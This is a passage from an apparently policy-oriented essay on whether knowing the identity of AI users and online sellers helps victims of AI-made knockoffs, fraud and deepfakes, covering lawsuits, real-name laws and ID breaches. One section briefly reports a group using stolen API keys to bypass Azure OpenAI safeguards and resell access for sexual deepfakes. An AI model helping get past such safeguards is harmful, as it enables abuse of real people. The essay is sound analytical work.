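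This is a good argument for KYC on some models. If Anthropic had known who its users were, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during those weeks. But the government wanted to keep a capability from a class of people, which only requires a provider to know its customers. The novelist also needs to link a particular book to a particular customer.

### Whom OpenAI's investigators could name

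OpenAI investigates abuse of its models and publishes some of the results. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes two covert influence campaigns, "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". These are political operations, not content businesses, but they show how much a provider can learn from account activity it still has.

Dark Clark ran a supposed Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center, whose leader, Mia Clark, was an AI-made persona. It spread false stories and fake audio clips, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence* that the operatives also used ChatGPT for internal reports about wages, hiring and firing. OpenAI concluded from these reports that a Russian group probably controlled the center. Its Latin American employees apparently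 didn't know whom they were working for.

OpenAI attributes the campaign to Russian actors without naming a government agency. It notes that they asked about Politology, a successor to the Russian mercenary force Wagner Group, far more than about any other Russian organisation. It describes the other campaign as Iranian. That campaign used at least seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Its operator resembled "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", but OpenAI doesn't attribute it to a specific firm.

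OpenAI may know more than it published, but in one case it had reports on the payroll and still publicly named only "Russian actors". A victim who wants to sue needs a particular defendant. These campaigns were also the most serious OpenAI had reported, rated 5 and 4 on its six-point impact scale. Few knockoffs would get that much attention from its investigators.

A provider also sees only what happens on its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that people who abuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an actor that OpenAI had already disrupted to an operation at Anthropic. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that were promoting a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*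 (2026), the operators had used VPNs, which conceal a user's internet address, and the articles on the institute's website didn't come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI would therefore have found no match for a victim who brought it one of those articles.

### From cloud computing to chatbots

The best-known proposal for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in AI covered training models rather than using them. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government should require cloud companies to identify customers who develop advanced AI. A few companies supply most of the necessary computing power, so they could check customers much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Heim and other colleagues later added that cloud companies could keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules.

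Ansari argues that the same companies could in principle apply such duties when people use models, but that nobody has worked out how. Training an advanced model is a long job for a large, identifiable customer, whereas use consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software.

Generating text takes far less computing than training a large model. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token, so a novel of 120,000 tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^16 operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. An operator would have to generate about four billion novels to use that much computing. Any computing threshold low enough to cover an AI content business would also cover nearly everyone else who uses a chatbot.

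The US has made little progress on identity rules for cloud customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order added reporting on AI training. In January 2024, the department proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the AI reporting. The 2021 order remained, but no final rule appears to have followed.

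Even that rule would not have covered most AI content businesses. It applied to services on which customers can run software they choose. A foreign operator would have had to prove their identity to rent a cloud computer and run an open-weight model on it, but probably not to write the same novels with a chatbot. American operators would have had no comparable duty.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of restricted technology through the cloud. This would give cloud companies a stronger reason to find out who their customers are and where they work. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would require AI companies to verify chatbot users' ages, which could mean ID checks for far more people, though neither bill is meant to trace what users make.

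### Models that need no account

Operators can avoid all of these checks by running an open-weight model on their own computers. In November, the software developer Willison (2026) reported running one such model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop. If a laptop generates 15 tokens a second, it can write a 120,000-token novel in a little over two hours. Running continuously, it could produce Hart's 200 novels in less than 19 days. That is about ten novels a day, which exceeds Amazon's limit of three new titles a day per account.

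This objection is very strong for ordinary books, songs and articles. An open-weight model doesn't have to match the best hosted one, because readers have already bought books that older models wrote. An operator can download a model once and keep using it whatever its developer or a government later decides. A universal ID check would mainly affect people who don't mind being identified or can't run a model themselves, while operators with something to hide would leave hosted services. Ansari cites similar arguments from other researchers, who expect a system built around large cloud companies to leave open-weight models ungoverned.

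A check on hosted models might still catch or discourage some operators, because convenience apparently matters even to people who should be careful. Hosted models need no setup and work on a phone, and the best ones are usually better than private models. Hart and Bill Johns both used them. The operatives behind Dark Clark discussed staff wages in ChatGPT, even though they had more to hide than a novelist and could have used a private model.

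But those people chose hosted models when signing up required little identification, so their choices don't show how many would have stayed if they had needed a passport. A provider could find out by requiring ID from a random tenth of new customers who generate book-length text, then comparing how many of them leave with how many of the others do. Researchers would also have to count the knockoff books on sale to learn whether the ID requirement reduced them.

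Know-your-customer (KYC) checks make more sense for capabilities that can do serious harm and that open-weight models can't yet match than for ordinary text generation. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers who write ordinary text and 20,000 who want a model for finding security flaws. At $5 a check, identifying the text customers costs $50 million and identifying the security customers costs $100,000. If most dishonest publishers switch models, the larger program might prevent 1,000 knockoffs that do $1,000 of harm each, or $1 million. Preventing a single $1 million break-in would cover the cost of the smaller program ten times over.

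Some capabilities that AI content businesses use might also justify a check. A company that clones voices could require customers to prove that the voice is theirs or that its owner has agreed. That would have protected the folk singer Murphy Campbell only if her imitator had used such a service, because voice-cloning models are also available to download.

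## From an account record to a lawsuit or prosecution

Suppose the novelist whose thriller an operator imitated gives up on the model providers and turns to Amazon, which has the account holder's name. To get it, she needs a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and in the United States she usually has to sue before she can get one. She can file the lawsuit without knowing the defendant's name.

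### Suing John Doe

The novelist files a complaint against "John Doe" and describes him by his pen name and Amazon listing. If her book is an American work, she must normally register the copyright before filing. Federal rules generally bar both sides from gathering evidence until they have conferred. She can't confer with someone she can't identify, so she asks the judge for permission to subpoena Amazon early.

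Amazon would typically notify the account holder and wait before handing over the name. During that time, the account holder can ask the court to cancel the subpoena, and a lawyer can do this without revealing who the client is.

If the name is Maya's, the novelist has found someone standing in for the operator. She can question Maya under oath, or subpoena the bank to find out where the royalties went next. Meanwhile, she has 90 days from filing to deliver the complaint to a defendant in the United States, unless the judge allows more time.

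A defendant who never responds can lose by default. The court then accepts the novelist's factual claims, though she still has to justify the amount she asks for. If she registered her copyright early enough, she can ask for between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. If one operator publishes ten knockoffs of the same thriller, she still gets only one award, because awards are counted by the number of her works infringed.

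She then has to collect the money. An American court can order an American bank to hand over what is in the operator's account, but a foreign court decides whether to enforce an American judgment. Suppose she has a 50 percent chance of tracing the real controller, an 80 percent chance of winning if she does, and a 30 percent chance of collecting if she wins. At the outset, a $30,000 judgment then has an expected value of $3,600, and her lawyers might charge $20,000 to get it.

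Congress created a cheaper forum, the Copyright Claims Board, which can award up to $30,000. But the claimant must already know whom to name, the other side can opt out, and the board can't hear claims against people or companies outside the United States. It does hear complaints about knowingly false takedown requests, so it might have suited Samantha Shokin if Media Nov had not been an Irish company.

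### When a court will unmask a speaker

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so American courts want some evidence before they unmask a critic. Many follow one of two state cases or combine them.

In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), Dendrite, a software company, wanted Yahoo to identify someone who had criticised it on a message board. A New Jersey appeals court said a plaintiff must try to notify the poster and allow time for a reply, quote the exact statements, and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the plaintiff's need for the name against the poster's right to speak anonymously. Dendrite failed because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

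*Doe v. Cahill* (2005) concerned online posts about a Delaware town councillor's mental state. The state's supreme court kept the requirements of notice and evidence but dropped the final weighing. A plaintiff must have enough evidence on every element that doesn't depend on the defendant's identity to survive a motion for summary judgment, which is a request to end a case before trial. The councillor failed because a reasonable reader would have taken the posts as opinion.

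The tests can produce different results. Suppose a company can prove that a false post cost it $500, and the poster is an employee who would lose her job if the company learned her name. Under *Cahill* the company gets the name, but a judge applying *Dendrite* could refuse to order its disclosure.

Plaintiffs in copyright cases can usually identify an anonymous defendant more easily, because courts give copying much less protection as speech. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York considered how concrete the claim was, how specific the request was, whether the plaintiff could get the name another way, how much the plaintiff needed it, and how much privacy the user could expect. An operator selling a copied thriller would probably lose on most of these points. An operator publishing AI-written attacks on a politician could presumably still rely on *Dendrite*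 or *Cahill*, since a person chose to publish them.

### A subpoena without a lawsuit

Section 512(h) of the US copyright statute lets a copyright owner subpoena a service for the identity of an alleged infringer without first filing a lawsuit. She gives a federal court clerk a copy of her takedown notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that she will use the name only to protect her copyright. If the papers meet the statute's requirements, the clerk issues the subpoena without a judge reviewing the claim. The service must then promptly disclose whatever identifying information it has.

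This works best against a company that hosts the copied material, such as YouTube. Appeals courts have held that it doesn't apply to internet providers that only carry traffic. It probably doesn't work against a model provider either, since the provider isn't hosting the finished book and has nothing to take down. It also covers only copyright, so a singer can't use it solely because someone cloned her voice. Shokin couldn't have used it to identify the people behind Media Nov's claim, because the section is for identifying alleged infringers, and Media Nov had accused her of infringing.

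The speed of a section 512(h) subpoena also attracts people who want to unmask a critic. Bayside Advisory, a company that said it owned photographs an anonymous Twitter user had posted while mocking a billionaire, sent Twitter one of these subpoenas. Twitter challenged it, and in 2022 a federal judge in California cancelled it, finding that the user had apparently made fair use of the photographs. A smaller service might have handed over the name to avoid the expense of a challenge.

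### Michael Smith's invented listeners

Michael Smith, who used bots to play AI-generated songs, lived in North Carolina and dealt with music distributors himself. He used most of his false names for invented listeners. According to the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024), he bought email addresses in bulk and at times had as many as 10,000 active accounts on streaming services. He told a debit card issuer that the invented listeners were employees, and he used VPNs to hide that the accounts all ran from his home.

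In October 2017, Smith emailed himself a calculation. He had 1,040 listener accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent a stream, they would bring in $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. The next year he began working with the head of an AI music company, which agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15 percent of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater.

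Prosecutors could quote Smith's emails, including one that said "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". They also followed $1.3 million in royalties from a company bank account to the debit cards that paid for the listener accounts. Distributors' records showed that Smith had lied when they questioned him. One distributor warned him about a suspicious song in March 2018 and told him in October that it would remove his music. He denied any fraud, and in 2023 he promised another distributor that he wouldn't fake streams.

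A company that knew who Smith was had reason to suspect him more than six years before prosecutors charged him in September 2024, so an identity check would not have shortened that time. A shared list of terminated customers, like the one banks use for merchants, might have shortened it, because later distributors could have turned him away.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to return $8 million. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years and that this was the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States. Smith told the court he hoped to work in audio production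 after prison so he could repay the money, which suggests he no longer has much of it.

The defendant's lawyers argued that the publicity was already a deterrent. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the judge that people commit this fraud because they see little legal risk. That perception has some basis, since there has been only one conviction so far. If prosecutors caught one in 50 such operators, the expected repayment on an $8 million fraud would be $160,000, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the fear of prison.

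### How Storm-2139 lost its anonymity

Microsoft started its case against a group it calls Storm-2139 without knowing any members' names. The group used API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Members bypassed the safeguards and resold access to people who used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Checking customers' identities would not have exposed the group, because the stolen keys belonged to real customers.

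In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unknown people in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the defendants of computer fraud, racketeering, and breaking copyright and trademark law. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and it unsealed the filings in January.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the members then began to expose one another. On a discussion board, someone wrote that a member known as "Fiz" had leaked his own name on two sites where programmers share code, and someone else linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, and one email identified "Drago". People also posted the lawyers' photographs and personal details.

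In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants who it believes live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. This meant the lawsuit didn't name the people an American court could reach most easily. In the complaint, Microsoft attributes the names to "investigation and discovery" and mentions code repositories and web addresses, but it doesn't say which company's records tied each alias to a person.

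Microsoft argues that the Virginia court has power over the foreign defendants because they used a server in Virginia and .org and .net addresses, which companies there manage. A judge may accept that argument, but a ruling in Virginia won't help Microsoft collect damages in Iran. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, reports only that Microsoft seized the group's domains. No arrest or award of damages appears to have followed.

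### San Francisco and the "nudify" sites

A "nudify" site turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most visited of these sites, some of whom he could not yet name. Fortune reported that the sites were based in Estonia, Serbia, Britain and elsewhere.

Victims have rarely been able to bring such cases themselves. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that it is "almost impossible to determine what website generated the images". The city doesn't have to trace a particular picture because it is suing the owners for running the sites. Victims may also fear putting their names on a lawsuit, although a federal judge let women suing xAI over sexual deepfakes remain pseudonymous, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In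 Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

By March 2025, San Francisco had identified several previously unknown owners and added them to the case. Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two of the sites, agreed that May to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. Some domain registrars and registries helped take sites down, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). They controlled the sites' domain names, which could be shut off even when the owner was abroad.

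As of February 2026, the city had served the complaint on eight defendants, two of whom had settled. It expected to win by default against three companies and was still trying to serve another defendant. Eleven sites had closed, at least in California. That count may overstate how much abuse has stopped, because a site that blocks Californians can still operate elsewhere.

Chiu has also acted against the companies that distribute these tools. In July 2026, his office sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026).

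### When the operator is abroad

Courts can act against property they control before anyone identifies the operator. In September 2026, Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 domain names from sites selling sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. The office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) mentions individuals under investigation but doesn't identify them. The office says it will watch for the sites returning at other addresses.

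Judges also enter default judgments against defendants who remain "John Does", as one did in *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (Justia). Such a judgment can permanently take away a domain, but the plaintiff has nobody to collect damages from. Occasionally, a distant defendant appears. Two men whom Google accused of running a network of hijacked computers persuaded a New York judge to set aside a default by arguing, among other things, that Google had not properly served them. The judge later entered a default judgment against them, according to the SDNY Blog.

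Punishing someone in another country usually requires that country's authorities to act. In November 2024, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation seized 240 domains from a business that sold kits for stealing passwords. Fifteen months later, an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group behind it to two to three years in prison and fined them about $30,000. After a similar seizure in September 2025, an investigation with foreign partners led to arrests in Nigeria that December.

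Those criminals were attacking banks and hospitals, among others. Police in Cairo or Lagos would have much less reason to spend months investigating a knockoff thriller. Extradition is also unlikely, because treaties typically require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. The FTC has said that civil suits barely deter distant scammers, and they probably deter knockoff publishers even less.

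### A network of 293 accounts and no name

Outside investigators can learn a lot about an operator without identifying it. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a McGill University study of 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted deepfakes of real influencers talking about the trade war between the United States and Canada. The accounts posted 3,201 videos between 7 August and 4 November 2026, which had 22.1 million plays in total.

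The researchers linked the accounts through shared formats, titles, captions and even typing errors. They also found originals of the stolen footage. In one video, the American creator Ashley Hetherington appears to discuss Canadian job losses, but the footage comes from a video she made about dating. Her hair and eyes closely match the original, but software has redrawn her mouth to fit a new voice.

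The accounts were less active when it was night in East and Southeast Asia, and some were set to Chinese or registered in China. The researchers concluded that someone outside North America almost certainly runs the network, but they could not tell who or why. All the accounts were still active on 11 November.

TikTok and Instagram may be able to learn more about who runs the network from email addresses, phone numbers and connection records. If Hetherington owns the copyright in her video, she could seek a section 512(h) subpoena to identify the operator of the Instagram account that copied it, but she might get only a disposable email address and a VPN's internet address. The network also has no visible way of making money, so there may be no payout record to follow.

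### Freezing the money of shops without names

Brand owners use "Schedule A" suits to reach money without knowing who owns it. The plaintiff sues dozens or hundreds of online shops at once and lists them in an attachment called Schedule A. Most of these suits allege trademark infringement, and Chicago's federal court hears more of them than any other court.

The plaintiff first asks the judge to keep the list secret and issue an order before the sellers know about the case. Marketplaces and payment companies then freeze the shops' balances and hand over their contact details. The plaintiff notifies the sellers only after that, usually by email. Some settle, but many never respond and lose by default. For counterfeits, the court can award between $1,000 and $200,000 per trademark and type of product, or up to $2 million if the seller acted wilfully. The marketplace pays the plaintiff from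 the frozen balance.

If 200 shops have an average of $800 in their accounts, a plaintiff can freeze $160,000 with a single lawsuit, without having to identify who ran the shops. In 2022, a federal appeals court allowed a case against a seller in China who had shipped one pair of basketball shorts to Illinois, so a single test purchase can be enough to give a court jurisdiction over a shop.

Serving the sellers can be harder. Some judges have held that an international treaty doesn't permit serving defendants in China by email. In *King Spider LLC v. 1692 They Missed one Sweatshirt*, a case begun in 2024, a federal judge in the Southern District of New York ordered the plaintiff in 2025 to report every 90 days on its efforts to serve eight defendants, including one called "Wolf clothing store".

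Critics say these suits deny sellers a fair hearing. The law professor Eric Goldman argues that they have affected hundreds of thousands of merchants, often without proper service or proof that the court has jurisdiction. The judge at first hears only the plaintiff, who may offer little evidence about any one shop. An honest seller with $3,000 frozen, for example, would probably accept a $1,500 settlement offer rather than pay a lawyer $10,000 to contest the case.

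Critics also dispute whether courts should freeze the money at all. In 1999, the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's assets just to secure a later award of damages. Schedule A plaintiffs avoid this limit by asking for the seller's profits instead, but critics point out that many end up taking fixed damages. In August 2025, John Kness, a federal judge in Chicago, criticised the secrecy and the grouping of unrelated sellers, and wrote that the practice should not continue in its present form.

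Rights-holders reply that a seller with advance notice could empty an account within hours and reopen under another name. Many sellers give false addresses, and suing them one at a time would cost more than most of them have. A seller who objects can ask the judge to release the money, and plaintiffs usually have to post a bond to cover losses from a wrongful freeze. Congress has long allowed courts to order seizures without notice in counterfeiting cases, and government agencies use similar methods. In June 2026, the FTC obtained an order in a consumer case after asking for an asset freeze without notice, though it named the companies and people it was suing.

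The reply is strongest for shops that do sell counterfeits under false names. No one knows how many of the listed shops do this, and default judgments don't help establish the number, because no defendant came to court to contest the evidence. Requiring separate proof for each shop before freezing its money would protect honest sellers without warning counterfeiters in advance.

An illustrator could use the same method against shops that sell mugs with her drawing of a fox, since some of these suits rely on copyright. She would have to register the drawing, find the shops and probably persuade a law firm to work for a share of the proceeds. How much she recovered would depend on how long the platforms hold the shops' earnings before paying them out. An account that earns $125 a month and is paid weekly never holds more than about $29. If the platform pays two months after the end of each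 month, as Amazon does with book royalties, the account holds at least $250. If she found 20 such accounts, they would hold at least $5,000 in total.

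## What identification costs legitimate anonymous users

Most burdens of identification are harder to measure than the money an honest shop loses when a court freezes its balance by mistake, because they fall on people whom nobody accuses of anything. They matter for the last of the five premises, that the harm prevented exceeds the burden on legitimate users.

### Four costs and the people who bear them

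Exposure happens when someone learns who is behind a pseudonym and can use that knowledge to hurt them. Exclusion happens when people can't pass a check because they don't have the required document. Self-censorship happens when people who could pass the check choose to stay silent instead. Wrongful refusal happens when a check turns away someone who meets its requirements.

A schoolteacher who writes erotic novels under a pen name could easily pass Amazon's identity check, but she could lose her job if her name leaked. A sex worker who sells videos under a stage name has more to fear, because a stalker could use her legal name to find her home. She may also have already lost her card processor, although her work is legal. A woman hiding from a violent former husband could come to harm even without a leak, because if she sells prints to European buyers from her new flat, Article 30 requires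 the marketplace to show them her address.

A nurse writing a book about fraud at her hospital might ask a chatbot to edit it. If the provider has her passport on file, she has to trust that the hospital's lawyers can't get her name, and she may abandon the book. A traceable pseudonym protects a writer only if whoever she fears can't force the provider to identify her. Dissidents are worse off because the government they fear may have that power.

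The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others, such as a transgender author whose passport shows a former name, have documents that cause them problems. When Amazon introduced identity checks for self-publishers in July 2024, Self-Publishing Advice, the blog of the Alliance of Independent Authors, pointed out that not everyone in every country has a government ID. Amazon offered an appeal but warned, in an announcement reprinted by the thriller writers' blog Kill Zone (2024), that it might close the accounts of people it couldn't verify and remove their titles from sale.

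One reader of that blog asked what would happen to pseudonymous writers, and the blogger didn't know. Amazon allows pen names, so some writers may be censoring themselves because of a rule that doesn't exist. A platform could prevent this by telling writers at sign-up who will see their real names.

### South Korea's real-name rule

The main natural experiment comes from South Korea, which from July 2007 to August 2012 made large websites verify the identity of people who posted on them. Both main parties supported the law after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012).

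The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2023), an English translation of the ruling that ended the country's identity-verification law, describes how the law worked. Most sites verified users through credit-rating agencies, which checked details such as name and resident registration number (assigned by the state to each citizen). Sites had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down. Users could still post under a nickname, but it could be traced to them. The law covered 35 sites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users.

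In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim (some indexes also list Alessandro Acquisti) counted posts that contained any of 34 swear words. On a political forum where people used nicknames, their share fell from 5.16 percent in the 60 days before the law to 3.71 percent in the 60 days after. In the same months of 2006, the share had risen from 5.95 to 6.68 percent. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share hardly changed.

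The Korean law seems to have made people somewhat more careful. But most large Korean sites had already checked users' registration numbers at sign-up, and their existing members didn't have to do anything new, so the law may have worked mainly by reminding people that someone could trace them.

In the first three weeks, posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 to 388 a day, while the number of people posting barely changed. Over six months, both numbers rose well above their earlier levels, and Cho and Kim concluded that the law had no lasting effect on participation.

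Totals may not show who left, however. Of the people who posted on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31 percent posted again in the month after, compared with 37 percent a year earlier. On the real-name forum, the same figure rose from 43 to 54 percent. Newcomers may have replaced people who left because of the law, and these figures can't show whether those who left had been abusive or were merely afraid.

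The Korean regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percent, according to Poynter (2012). Cho and Kim found a larger effect, but they measured it on one political forum using a fixed list of words, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Even on that forum, the law lowered the share of posts containing those words by only about one or two percentage points in its first 60 days.

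### The breach and the court's ruling

In July 2011, hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, and took data on about 35 million accounts in a country of about 50 million people. The data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers, which in most cases people could not change. Korean sites had collected these numbers before the law required them to verify users, so the law was not solely to blame, but it gave them a legal reason to keep holding identity data.

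A year later, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down. The judges accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identification was a suitable way to pursue it, but they objected that the state had less intrusive options. Police could trace abusers through internet addresses, sites could remove illegal posts, and courts could punish the people responsible. Abusers might escape tracing by using another person's computer, but they could evade the real-name rule just as easily with someone else's name and number, Korea's version of the straw account.

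The judges also found that the rule had little benefit to weigh against its burden. The regulator's research showed no significant fall in abusive posts, and users could move to foreign sites. Facebook and Twitter were exempt, according to *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012). YouTube avoided the rule in 2009 by turning off uploads for anyone whose country setting was Korea, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), but users could choose another country.

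The ruling covers all four costs in some form, though the judges didn't discuss mistaken refusals of people with valid details. They thought people unsure of what the law prohibited would rather say nothing than give their names. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number couldn't post at all. Sites had to keep the data for as long as a post stayed up, possibly forever, which raised the risk of leaks. The court also said the law treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

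Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that the court has since voted five to four to uphold an identity rule for message boards run by public institutions.

### From commenters to sellers

Someone about to post an insult in anger may stop if they remember that the police can find them. An operator with 20 accounts has had time to weigh the income against the risk, and can pay people like Maya to be the ones who can be traced. Identification would therefore probably reduce knockoffs by less than the fall in swearing suggests.

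Piracy is a closer comparison. In *The Impact of Anonymity*, Li and Hui used more than 1.9 million posts from three large Chinese forums to study a real-name rule that took effect in June 2017. The rule reduced piracy only very briefly and increased it in the long run. If the same is true elsewhere, a platform that measures the effect of a new identity check after two months could mistake a long-run increase in piracy for a decrease.

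Other evidence from China is more favourable. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two investment platforms that introduced real-name verification at different times, and found that information on the platform with verification improved relative to information on the other. People who post about shares can profit by misleading others, so their motives are closer to an operator's than an angry commenter's. But they may also want readers to trust them over many posts, whereas the buyer of a knockoff seldom checks the pen name's history.

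Identification rules also affect novelists and commenters differently. A novelist who dislikes the rule will probably comply, because she would lose most of her readers if she left Amazon, while a commenter loses little by leaving a site. Amazon already has the novelist's tax and bank details, so a passport check reveals little more about her. Established sellers are therefore less likely than commenters to censor themselves, though the check could still stop a nervous writer from publishing a first book.

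Chatbots resemble the Korean forums more closely. Most users earn nothing from what they write, many ask about politics or illness, and those who object to an identity check can switch to an open-weight model. Checking the identity of everyone who uses a model would therefore cause more self-censorship than checking people who collect royalties.

### Where the identity documents end up

In October 2025, the messaging service Discord announced that hackers had broken into 5CA, one of its customer support contractors. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says the hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The photos came from users who were appealing decisions about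 their age. Some of these users had presumably been refused only because Discord's software wrongly estimated that they were too young, and their IDs were exposed because they appealed.

A much larger breach came to light on 1 September 2026. *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs, 2026) described a criminal website that offered scans of more than 153 million licences from the United States and Canada. Krebs asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to search for their licences, and found nine of them. All nine people had been travelling on or near the date stamped on their scan, and several had rented a car from Hertz.

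The scans were traced to IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks licences for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. It kept the scans in its cloud to compare with later visits. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company told Illinois officials the hackers had access for at least five months and that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people. Repeated scans of the same licence might explain some of the gap between that estimate and the 153 million scans the hackers offered, but IDScan says it hasn't seen all the stolen data. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the breach on a page of its website that was set to be hidden from search engines.

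A scan of a driving licence puts a user's face, legal name and home address in one file. If a woman has moved to get away from her former husband, he would need only that file to find her.

Persona is a company that verifies users for OpenAI, among others. According to reports in February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of its source files on the open internet. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reports that the code covered 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage.

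Persona's security director replied that the files held only code that any visitor's browser already downloads, on a test site with no customer data. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026) admits that the company had no clear policy on such files and says it shut the site within an hour of learning about them. Persona also said that no customer uses all 269 checks and that it works with no federal agency, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). Nobody has shown that a passport or selfie leaked. The case is better evidence of how little users know about a check, because someone who uploads a passport usually can't tell which of the 269 the client has ordered.

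The researchers also exposed Persona employees by publishing names they found in the code. *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026) reproduces an email in which Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said that some of these people, including interns and recent graduates, were receiving violent threats. vmfunc took the list down but noted that copies survived in a dozen places.

Nobody can steal an ID after a company has really deleted it, so EFF, a digital rights group, is too pessimistic about deleted IDs when it argues that leaks of collected IDs are only a matter of time. Amazon promises to delete IDs once a check is complete, but users have to take such promises on trust. Discord said its partners deleted most IDs immediately after confirming a user's age, but in an archived version of its help page, which Gioino found, it told some British users that Persona could keep their information for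 up to seven days.

### What American law protects

In *Talley v. California* (1960), the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that every handbill must name the people who wrote and distributed it. Manuel Talley had handed out leaflets calling for a boycott of merchants who sold goods from companies that discriminated in hiring. The city said the rule helped it find people responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel. The court objected that the rule applied to every handbill and that fear of reprisals might deter peaceful discussion of important matters.

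Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 over leaflets opposing a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects an author's decision to stay anonymous, just as it protects decisions about what to write. Ohio could punish fraud and libel directly without demanding every pamphleteer's name. The Korean judges later reasoned similarly.

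Commercial speech, which mainly means speech that proposes a sale, gets less protection. The government can ban misleading advertising, and it can regulate truthful advertising if the rule directly serves a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary. Fraud gets no protection. But a novel doesn't become commercial speech just because its author sells it, so a law against pen names would face the stricter test. That test wouldn't protect a listing that falsely names a famous novelist as the author of a knockoff.

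*Talley* and *McIntyre* concerned laws that required people to show their names to every reader, which is a heavier burden than giving a name to Amazon in confidence. *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002) is a closer comparison, because it concerned an Ohio village that required door-to-door canvassers to register with the mayor. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement for religious and political canvassers, but suggested that a rule limited to commerce and fundraising might have survived.

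On that reasoning, the INFORM Act looks fairly safe from a constitutional challenge, and a law requiring identification from everyone who writes with a chatbot looks much less so. The second prediction became less certain after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when the Supreme Court let Texas require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so Amazon and Anthropic can impose their own identity checks either way.

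### A million accounts

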